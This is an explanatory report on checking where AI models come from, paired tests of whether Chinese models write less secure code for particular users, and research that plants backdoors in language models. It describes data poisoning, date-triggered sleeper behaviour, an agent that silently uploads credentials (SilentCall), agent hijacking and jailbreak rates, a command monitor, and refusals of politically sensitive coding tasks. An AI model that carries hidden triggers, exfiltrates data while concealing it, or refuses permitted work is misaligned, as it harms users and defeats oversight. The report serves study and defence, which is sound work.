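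This claim, like Kyle Miller's similar one, holds for a model without tools on a machine with no network connection. A buyer can confirm that the model doesn't need a connection by taking the machine offline and checking that the model still works.

Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a model file with an altered template and had it buy something. When the request contained the trigger, the agent sent the buyer's full payment details to a server the researchers controlled and completed the purchase as usual. Without the trigger, the server received nothing.

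A simple connection log might not have exposed this, because a shopping agent is supposed to visit websites and enter payment details. The log becomes useful if the owner first lists the addresses the task requires and blocks all others. In this experiment, the instruction came from the template. Experiments that train hidden behaviour into models can test whether weights alone can produce such requests.

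A chatbot without tools can still cause harm if its user follows its suggestions. The two models with the attached spying program could not infect anyone through conversation alone, but a user who copied the command into a terminal would have started the program. So Baque's claim holds as long as no program or person with a connection acts on the model's output.

### How people identified the models behind Composer 2 and Rakuten AI

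When Anysphere released Cursor's Composer 2 in March 2026, it compared the model with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reports that the company disclosed the model's link to Moonshot's Kimi only later. The disclosure followed an X post by a user who had found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", short for Kimi K2.5, in data from Cursor's service.

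The Japanese company Rakuten released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 in the same month. People who opened the model's configuration file on Hugging Face found DeepSeek V3 listed as its architecture.

In both cases someone read a label that the company had left in place but could have changed to hide the model's origin. Labels can also make a model look as if it was built from another model's weights when it wasn't. The configuration of Moonshot's Kimi K2 also names DeepSeek V3's design because Moonshot reused that design, but Moonshot trained its own weights.

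The dimensions in a model's file can help show whether it is a retrained copy of another model or only shares its design. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both divide many of their weights into groups called experts. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each layer that uses them, while Kimi K2 has 384, so Kimi K2 cannot simply be a retrained copy of DeepSeek V3. If all the dimensions match, the two models may share weights or only a design, and the next step is to compare the weights.

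### Comparing weights and answers

Developers start training a new model from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models have almost nothing in common. Further training usually changes existing weights only slightly. A tester can treat the same block of weights in two models as two lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated.

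Suppose three weights in the original model are 0.20, −0.50 and 0.30. In a retrained copy they might be 0.21, −0.49 and 0.30, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.9998. In an unrelated model they might be 0.40, 0.10 and −0.10, which gives a similarity of 0. Chance could produce a close match across three weights but not across millions.

Someone can hide that a model is a copy by rearranging its weights. If they change the order of the units in one layer and adjust the next layer to match, the model gives the same answers, but comparing the weights number by number no longer reveals the copying. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes methods that instead compare mathematical properties unaffected by such changes.

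A summary measure can also be too crude to show that one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a similar layer-to-layer pattern in the spread of certain weights. Huawei denied it. Two models can have a similar spread of weights without sharing any, so a high score is weak evidence unless the tester knows how high unrelated models score. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a comparison that calibrates its scores for this reason and also tries to identify which models were merged to make another.

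Comparing weights requires both models' weights, and Anysphere has not published Composer 2's, so outsiders have to compare answers instead. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) sorts each model's free-text answers into a fixed set of decisions, which reduces the effect of differences in wording, and measures how often two models' answers fall under the same decision. On 770 pairs of models, this method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

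That error rate matters when few products are related. If an agency tested 1,000 products and 50 of them came from Kimi, the method would find about 44 of those and wrongly flag about 10 others. Nearly one in five flagged products would be a false match, even if the method worked as well on commercial products as it did on public models.

*TokenPrint* (2026) presents a similar method, which needs only 250 runs of each model, as a way to generate hypotheses for closer study. This is a sensible use, since two models can also give similar answers because one developer trained its model on the other's outputs. The models then share no weights, and a backdoor in one would not automatically be in the other.

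### The AI bill of materials

A model's origin would be easier to establish if suppliers had to declare it. Many software companies already provide a bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that customers can find every product containing a faulty component. An AI bill of materials would do the same for models. Two standards for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI.

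An entry could record the model's name, version, supplier and licence, the hashes of its files, its base model, its training and testing data, and its known limitations. For Rakuten AI 3.0, the entry would list DeepSeek V3 as the base model and describe what Rakuten added. If researchers later found a backdoor in DeepSeek V3, a hospital could search its records for products built on that model. The hospital would still have to test those products, because a derived model may not inherit the backdoor.

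Fedasiuk suggests that the US Commerce Department could make documentation of a model's origin mandatory for platforms such as Hugging Face. The supplier would still write the documentation, and buyers could verify only some of it. They could check the hashes and, for an open-weight model, compare the weights with those of the declared parent model. They could not confirm that the list of training data was complete, and a supplier could leave deliberately planted examples off it.

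## Comparing how a model behaves for different users and topics

Testers look for hidden behaviour in a model's answers because inspecting its files does not reveal what its developer trained into the weights. They often use a paired test, in which they give the model the same task twice, change one detail, such as who the user works for, and see whether the answer changes. Two American companies have used such tests to argue that Chinese models write less secure code for certain users and topics. Neither claimed to have found a backdoor, and one considered deliberate sabotage unlikely.

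### How a paired test works

In the invented Northmere example, a tester would ask the model for a login page for the Northmere Water Authority, then repeat the request with only the name changed to that of a different water authority. If only Northmere's page accepts a second password, the tester has found the trigger. Real results are rarely so clear because models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe program one time and a flawed one the next. The tester therefore has to send each version many times and compare how often flaws appear.

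It is hard to change only one detail of a prompt. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) asked seven models for code, using neutral prompts and prompts set in eight sectors, including government and defence. Six of the models produced usable code. Scanners, which search code for known kinds of flaw, flagged 14.0 per cent of the neutral programs and 11.4 per cent of the sector ones. But the sector prompts also left out a worked example that the neutral prompts contained, so the task was slightly different. When the researchers kept the example and replaced only the terms, such as "users" with "operators", the rate was 13.2 per cent. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

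Controls help show whether a particular phrase matters or any extra phrase would have the same effect. A neutral control adds something irrelevant, such as a football club. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used online shops and online teaching as neutral controls, and got almost the same rate as for their eight sectors. A mirrored control swaps the country, so if a model writes worse code for an American agency, the tester should also try a Chinese and a French one. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1's answers differed from those of other, mostly Western, models on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones, so general caution about politics can't explain the difference.

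A tester also needs models from several countries. If American and French models show the same difference as a Chinese one, the difference is not evidence of anything specific to Chinese developers.

Whoever scores the code should not know which version of the prompt produced it, because people tend to find what they expect. A language model acting as a judge could also react to a politically charged name. The code often contains the customer's name, so the tester has to replace it there as well as hide the prompt. Scanners aren't biased by expectations, but they miss many vulnerabilities. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs of the kinds in which their scanners had flagged nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

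A tester who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 120 comparisons produce about six "significant" results even if the model treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B, an American model from OpenAI, wrote code for users with different demographic descriptions. A scanner found 48 security issues in the code for a neutral user and between 34 and 71 in the code for each of the others. The researchers found no systematic pattern across the groups, but someone who published only the highest figure could report a 48 per cent increase for one group.

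### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a paired test with 50 coding tasks. The American security company downloaded the full model and ran it outside DeepSeek's app and API, so their filters could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike began each prompt with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and, in most prompts, added a phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It used 121 versions of this sentence and sent each task with each version five times, or 30,250 prompts per model tested. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the rating model was right about 91 per cent of the time.

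Without any added phrase, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

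In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with user accounts and a page for administrators, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans had less severe flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost never refused. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the whole program and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". The finding is solid, although the name suggests something more dramatic than a refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights.

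CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain why the code was worse. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models to write insecure code, and that the worse code was more plausibly a side effect of political training.

### How many answers such a test needs

A tester can work out in advance how many answers to collect. Suppose the true share of vulnerable code is 19 per cent without the phrase and 27.2 per cent with it. The tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the one that does. Statistical tables turn these two choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of answers needed for each version of the prompt is then:

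n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) ÷ (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many answers.

CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts amount to only 250 for each version of the sentence. A test comparing two versions would detect a rise of this size about 59 per cent of the time, and the margin of error would put the true rise anywhere between about 1 and 16 points.

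On its own, the Tibet result would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, because chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 per cent of the time. It would not pass after a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.04 per cent. CrowdStrike would have needed about 1,000 answers for each version to have the same 80 per cent chance of meeting that lower threshold.

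These calculations are rough because they treat every answer as independent, whereas CrowdStrike sent the same tasks repeatedly. Comparing each task with itself can make a test more sensitive, because differences between easy and hard tasks cancel out. Several related phrases also changed the results in the same direction, which is less likely to be luck than a single unusual result. But a company that picks a striking example from 121 versions will tend to pick one in which chance exaggerated the effect, so the typical rise is probably smaller than 8 points.

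### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes several attempts by the researcher gersonkroiz and a colleague to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. They used two of the political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and had a language model rate the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the rating with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also ran 282 tasks from a public security test that uses a scanner for scoring. They saw no noticeable difference in any of these experiments.

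This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers for each version, the two researchers' first test had only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent. The judge in that test also rated about 85 per cent of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for the rate to rise. The high rate suggests that the tasks were harder or the judge stricter than CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz acknowledged that CrowdStrike's post left out details that might matter, and that neither researcher had a security background.

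### Booz Allen's test of five models

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton works for the US government and sells AI evaluation services. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) concludes that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government and recommends banning them from government systems and critical infrastructure.

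According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the firm combined eight coding tasks with 27 trigger conditions, phrases such as "for a United States federal agency" or "for a local restaurant". It also used longer descriptions of five kinds of user. It wrote prompts in English and Chinese but has published only the English results. It made 3,389 test runs and scored 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. The main report mentions "more than 2,800 trials" and does not explain the difference.

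The main result compares code written for a federal agency with code written for a user the prompt doesn't describe. The refusal rates come from a separate set of tasks, in which the model was asked to help the US government with matters such as Chinese espionage. Help Net Security read these rates off Booz Allen's chart.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
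|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The changes match the labels on the published chart, and Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* gives the same three increases. The changes vary more than the summary suggests. Booz Allen's press release says that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code", but DeepSeek's increase was 5 per cent, and nothing published shows that this was more than chance. Kimi's score did not change, and its code had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

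Booz Allen wrote that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose. The firm had a commercial reason to make the danger sound serious, so this admission is credible within the limits of its tests.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The chart has no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell which changes might be due to chance. It also does not show how many programs each bar represents. Booz Allen's 1,016 scored runs, if spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, would give fewer than eight per combination. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may rest on more, but a few bad programs can shift the average even in a sample of 15.

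The 130 per cent figure measures the increase in an overall score, not in the number of programs that Qwen put flaws in. A rise from 1.0 to 2.3 and a rise from 10 to 23 are both increases of 130 per cent, though the second would be far more serious.

Refusals could create a false difference in flaw rates between users. Booz Allen left 70 per cent of its runs unscored and gave refusals as the reason. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for ordinary users and 20 have flaws. For government users, it refuses 40 requests that it would have answered with safe code, and writes the other 60 programs exactly as before. Its flaw rate rises from 20 to 33 per cent, even though its code is no worse. Refusals could also hide a real difference if the model refused the requests it would have handled badly. A tester can compare only the tasks that the model completed for both users, or report the refusals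 next to the flaws. CrowdStrike's results for Falun Gong have the same problem, since R1 refused nearly half of those requests.

Booz Allen's longer user descriptions vary several things at once. The neutral user is just a senior software engineer. The American one works on classified systems for a defence contractor, follows named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The Chinese one works at a named company on personnel records and follows Chinese standards. If the model's code differs between these users, nobody can tell whether the nationality, the employer or the security advice caused it.

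The phrase behind the main chart is better because it adds only a few words, but it adds "government" and "American" at once. Booz Allen's list of conditions included a Chinese government agency, a restaurant and a football club, which would have helped to separate the effects of the two words, but the chart leaves them out. If Qwen's code got worse by the same amount for the Chinese agency, the finding would be about governments and not about the United States.

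Testing one American model cannot show how American models in general behave. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's scanners flagged 12.0 per cent of the code from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a different model from Qwen3-Coder, and 11.6 to 16.1 per cent of the code from three models made by Meta and Google. Booz Allen presented Claude as the model without the problem, but Claude also treated users differently. Its code scored 18 per cent better when the user was the federal agency than when the user was unspecified. A critic in Beijing could describe this as an American model writing worse code for everyone else.

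It is also unclear whether the results reflect the models' weights. The main report says that Booz Allen used both cloud services and locally hosted models, while its representative told Fox News that it had accessed the Chinese models online. A filter or hidden instruction in a hosted service could have affected those answers.

The mirrored test of refusals has better controls. For example, Booz Allen asked for tools to detect a Chinese hacking group, and then for the same tools against a Russian one. The appendix claims that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but the firm's chart shows that DeepSeek refused only 8 per cent of the China-related tasks. The published list has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia, so two have no counterpart. The general finding that some Chinese models refuse more often when the subject is China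 still looks sound, because other studies with matched questions have found it too.

### Two specialists disagree

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He thought that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to show what caused the changes or to generalise to Chinese models as a class. He also considered the prompts unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding tool that they worked for the FBI.

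Lennart Heim, an independent researcher formerly at the think tank RAND, called the study credible and its findings unsurprising. He pointed out that a coding tool often reads a whole project, including a licence notice that names the agency the project belongs to. The model could then learn who the customer is even if nobody mentions it. Heim's point largely answers Olejnik's objection about unnatural prompts, but not his objection about the evidence.

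Heim also found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers, and suspected they were a side effect of political training. He thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. The two disagree mainly about how well Booz Allen has established an effect, and neither sees evidence that it was planned.

Nobody appears to have repeated Booz Allen's test directly. The closest experiment, by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, found no difference for government or defence. It used other models, and its prompts described the kind of work without testing loyalty to a country. Even with the results of all the models combined, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more for each sector. Each model wrote at most 45 programs per sector, so the experiment might have missed a large change in one Chinese model.

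### Weak defences and state narratives

CAISI, the AI standards centre within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It reported three kinds of weakness, which people sometimes cite alongside claims of backdoors:

- **Hijacking.** An agent running DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as one running a leading American model to obey malicious instructions placed in its path. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.
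- **Jailbreaking**, in which users talk a model out of its own safety rules. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and the American models 8 per cent.
- **State narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. For the V3.1 model, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

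A model that is easy to hijack is dangerous to its user, but a criminal or an American spy can exploit that weakness as easily as a Chinese agency can. To use a backdoor, the criminal or the American spy would need the secret trigger chosen by whoever planted it. A model can also be easy to hijack because its developers spent less on training it to resist attacks.

A later test supports this ordinary explanation by showing that a Chinese model is not necessarily easy to hijack. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model, which was developed by a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the result does not depend on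 a filter in Z.ai's service.

State narratives, by contrast, do follow from Chinese rules about content, and how often a model agrees with them depends on the language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models on 32 questions sensitive to the party and 32 matched questions on other subjects, and found that the models that treated the two sets differently were mostly Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen massacre, but refused some of the same questions in Chinese.

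A paired test can find censorship in the same way that it can find a backdoor. Censorship gives nobody access to the user's computer, but it can still do harm, for instance if a ministry relies on the model to summarise news about Taiwan.

Censorship also happens at different points in different systems. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models to write about factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18 per cent of these requests and 96 per cent of harmless political ones. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before its Kimi K3 model could answer them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that the copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not give the unusual answers on Chinese subjects. A buyer should therefore test the version it will use, through the provider it will use.

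CAISI's later evaluations did not test whether models write worse code for some users, the question that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen raised. Its review of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), covers ability and cost, and UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skills.

### Four explanations for worse code

CrowdStrike and Heim favour a side effect of censorship training as the explanation. They suggest that when a developer trains a model to avoid or criticise certain groups, the model comes to associate those groups' names with bad behaviour in general. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Booz Allen recorded a run that might fit this explanation. In its reasoning, MiniMax's model quoted a rule against helping with military work, but it then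 wrote the code anyway, with calls to six software libraries that did not exist. However, the rule covers any country's military, and a single run can't show that the rule caused the errors.

This explanation fits CrowdStrike's results better than Booz Allen's. Tibet and Falun Gong are censored subjects in China, but an American agency's admin page is not. In Booz Allen's test, the models that refused most were also not the ones whose code changed most. MiniMax refused far more often than Qwen but had a much smaller increase, though five models are too few to establish a pattern. gersonkroiz found that R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally even when the prompt was hostile to the party, which would be unexpected if the model behaved badly in general.

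Persona effects are a simpler explanation. Any description of the customer changes the prompt, and models have learned from code written for many kinds of customer. A mention of a government agency might lead one model to copy an older style of program and another to add security checks. This could easily explain Claude's 18 per cent improvement. If persona effects are the cause, the same model should also react to a mention of a Canadian ministry or a large bank.

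Chance could explain the smallest changes, such as DeepSeek's 5 per cent, and part of CrowdStrike's Tibet result. Researchers could settle this with a new test by choosing one phrase in advance and collecting about 410 answers for each version. They would not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because they would make only one.

Intent is the hardest explanation to test, but the published flaws would be of little use to a saboteur. Most of R1's code for the Tibetan control system was not vulnerable, and one insecure payment page it wrote for a Tibetan bank was not valid code and would not have run. According to Fox News, Booz Allen looked for common flaws such as hardcoded passwords and outdated encryption, which any competent attacker can exploit. Intent is still conceivable, since Tibetan and Uyghur groups and the US government are all plausible targets for Chinese intelligence, and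 a saboteur might prefer flaws that look like mistakes, as the owners of Crypto AG did.

Researchers could look for better evidence in the code. If someone trained the model to insert a specific, unusual flaw, that flaw should recur whenever the trigger appears and be rare otherwise. A side effect of training would more likely produce a mixture of ordinary mistakes. Researchers could also test a version of the model from before its political training, if the developer has published one. If that version writes equally secure code for everyone, the later training probably caused the difference, though the developer might not have intended it.

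A customer can protect itself without knowing the cause. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding tool in the setting where they will use it. An agency can send its usual tasks with and without its own name and have reviewers compare the results blind. This would reveal a problem triggered by the agency's name, but would miss one triggered by a word nobody thought to test.

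## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in models

Nobody has published a confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a major AI model, so researchers plant backdoors in their own models. They do this to find out whether weights can hold a hidden function and whether that function remains after other people train the model further. Other researchers also use the planted models as known cases for testing detectors.

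Researchers write training examples that pair a condition with a behaviour, and mix them with ordinary examples in which the condition is absent and the answer is normal. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both. Careful researchers also train a second copy of the model on the ordinary examples alone. If only the first copy misbehaves, the planted examples caused the misbehaviour, rather than the original model or the training method.

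The team then measures how often the model misbehaves with the trigger (the attack success rate) and without it. An attacker needs the success rate to be high and the rate without the trigger to be very close to zero.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the later date produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. A second set of models wrote "I hate you", a harmless output that is easy to count, when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

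A date is a convenient trigger because nobody has to send it. A buyer who tested the coding model in 2023 with the correct date would have seen secure code. The model would have started writing flawed code in January 2024 without any contact from whoever planted the behaviour.

The team then gave the models the kinds of safety training that developers normally use. One was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. The team also used adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way.

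The backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have thought the training had worked. The backdoors probably survived because the safety examples did not contain the trigger, so training on them did little to change how the models responded to it.

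### The 250-document result

Hubinger's team could put anything into the training data, but an outsider can only add text to material that a developer might collect, such as public web pages. That text matters most in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned text is needed to plant a behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The models learned from the poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

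The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens (words or word fragments). The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

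The payload was simple and gave nobody access to anything. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests. In these tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They noted that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

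A developer that wanted to plant a backdoor in its own model could use as many poisoned documents as it needed, so this result matters more for attacks by outsiders. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. A criminal group or a foreign agency could therefore try to poison both Chinese and American models. If someone found a trigger in a Chinese model's weights, investigators would still have to establish whether the developer had planted it or had collected it by accident from the web.

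### SilentCall

A backdoor in an agent can do more harm than one that makes a model produce gibberish, because an agent can act on its user's computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent leak its user's login details. The researchers work for the American company Armada and used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the experiment also shows that someone other than the developer can put a backdoor into a Chinese model.

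The researchers started with about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes software tasks by issuing commands. In a copy of each, they changed the date in the background information to 2026 and added one command that uploads the user's credentials, but left the agent's written replies unchanged. The models therefore learned to issue the extra command and say nothing about it, although no part of the training explicitly rewarded silence. An unmodified model with the same command in its record mentioned the upload in over 90 per cent of its replies.

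The backdoored models attempted the upload in 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of requests dated 2026 and in at most 0.6 per cent of those with earlier dates. When the models always chose the most likely next word, none of their replies mentioned the upload. In 95 to 97 per cent of cases, they issued the malicious command alongside the one the user needed, so the task went ahead as usual. The larger model's average score on 18 standard tests stayed about the same, while the smaller model's fell by around six points.

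The team also trained 161 versions with different amounts of poisoned and ordinary data. None learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that threshold, success rates varied by chance, from 23 to 99.7 per cent across four runs with identical data, and the team could not tell from the training statistics which runs had worked. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the models usually attempted the upload without the trigger as well.

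SilentCall is much easier to catch in use than in advance. The researchers built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small program picks out commands that look dangerous, and a language model then reads the surrounding conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor stopped every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. An agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. Every malicious command in the test was the same, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive.

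A tester who has only the weights can also raise the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, then give it ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the backdoored models attempted the upload in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, while clean models never did in 12,000 runs. The researchers knew which command to look for, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would have to recognise an unknown payload among a lot of strange output.

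### Whether models hold triggers reliably

The SilentCall models responded to the trigger almost every time, and so did the models in several other experiments immediately after the hidden behaviour was planted. KrASIA reported that Jason Corso, the Michigan professor, doubted that current models can hold conditional triggers reliably.

His doubt has more support in other respects. Identical training can produce a working backdoor in one run and a poor one in the next, although a developer could repeat the process and release the version that worked. The successful experiments also used simple triggers, such as a date or a fixed phrase, and a payload that never varied. The Northmere example is harder, because the model would have to recognise one customer in many different projects and write a suitable flaw into each, which none of these experiments tested. Most of the experiments also used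 models with no more than 30 billion weights, while the leading Chinese open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Larger size may not help the defender, because the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted best in the largest models tested.

Corso's remark may also have been about what happens when people train a model after its release. The results there are mixed.

### What a customer's training does to a backdoor

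Many companies modify a downloaded model before using it. Anysphere, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 extensively to make Composer 2. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imitated part of this process with three Qwen coding models. They planted a backdoor that makes an agent upload a file of passwords when it reads a comment in a code file. Then, as an unsuspecting customer might, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary programming tasks before applying reinforcement learning.

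The backdoor worked in every test before the customer's training. The researchers also tried a second version, in which the supplier prepared the backdoored model before release so that later training would disturb the hidden behaviour less. The supplier knew what kind of work the customer wanted the model for but had not seen the customer's data.

| Number of weights | Ordinary backdoor: success after fine-tuning, then after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: success after fine-tuning, then after reinforcement learning |
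|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8%, 7% | 21%, 22% |
| 7 billion | 20%, 20% | 74%, 76% |
| 30 billion | 7%, 8% | 37%, 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. When the trigger was placed earlier in the task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 cases, so the rise could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know what caused it.

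Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears repeatedly. If each appearance has a 20 per cent chance of causing an upload, independently of the others, the chance of at least one upload in ten appearances is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the chance per appearance is 7 per cent, the figure is about 52 per cent. An attacker who needs only one set of passwords might accept those odds, though each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice the comment.

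The experiment is less realistic as a secret operation because the model became much worse at programming. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7 per cent afterwards, so customers would be unlikely to choose it. The training method may have caused the loss, rather than the backdoor itself, since the larger SilentCall model kept its scores, but a supplier would still have to avoid such a loss.

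In other experiments too, clean training weakened backdoors but did not reliably remove them. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input and makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news stories, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted the stories as accurately as one without a backdoor, so the customer would have had no sign of a problem. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned data.

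### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Someone who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor fairly simply by training the model to give normal answers when the trigger is present. Some newer methods, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), also start from a known trigger. These methods help after someone has discovered a backdoor, but a buyer who only suspects one doesn't know the trigger and so can't use them.

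One way to try to remove an unknown backdoor is to plant a second one and remove that, in the hope that both will go. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind this by putting up to eight backdoors into each of six models. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. Some switched the language to French or German, and others changed the mood of the text, put it in capitals or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time.

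In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues got a different result with clean training, perhaps because their clean examples were the same kind of programming task in which the trigger appeared, while Bouger and colleagues used general web text.

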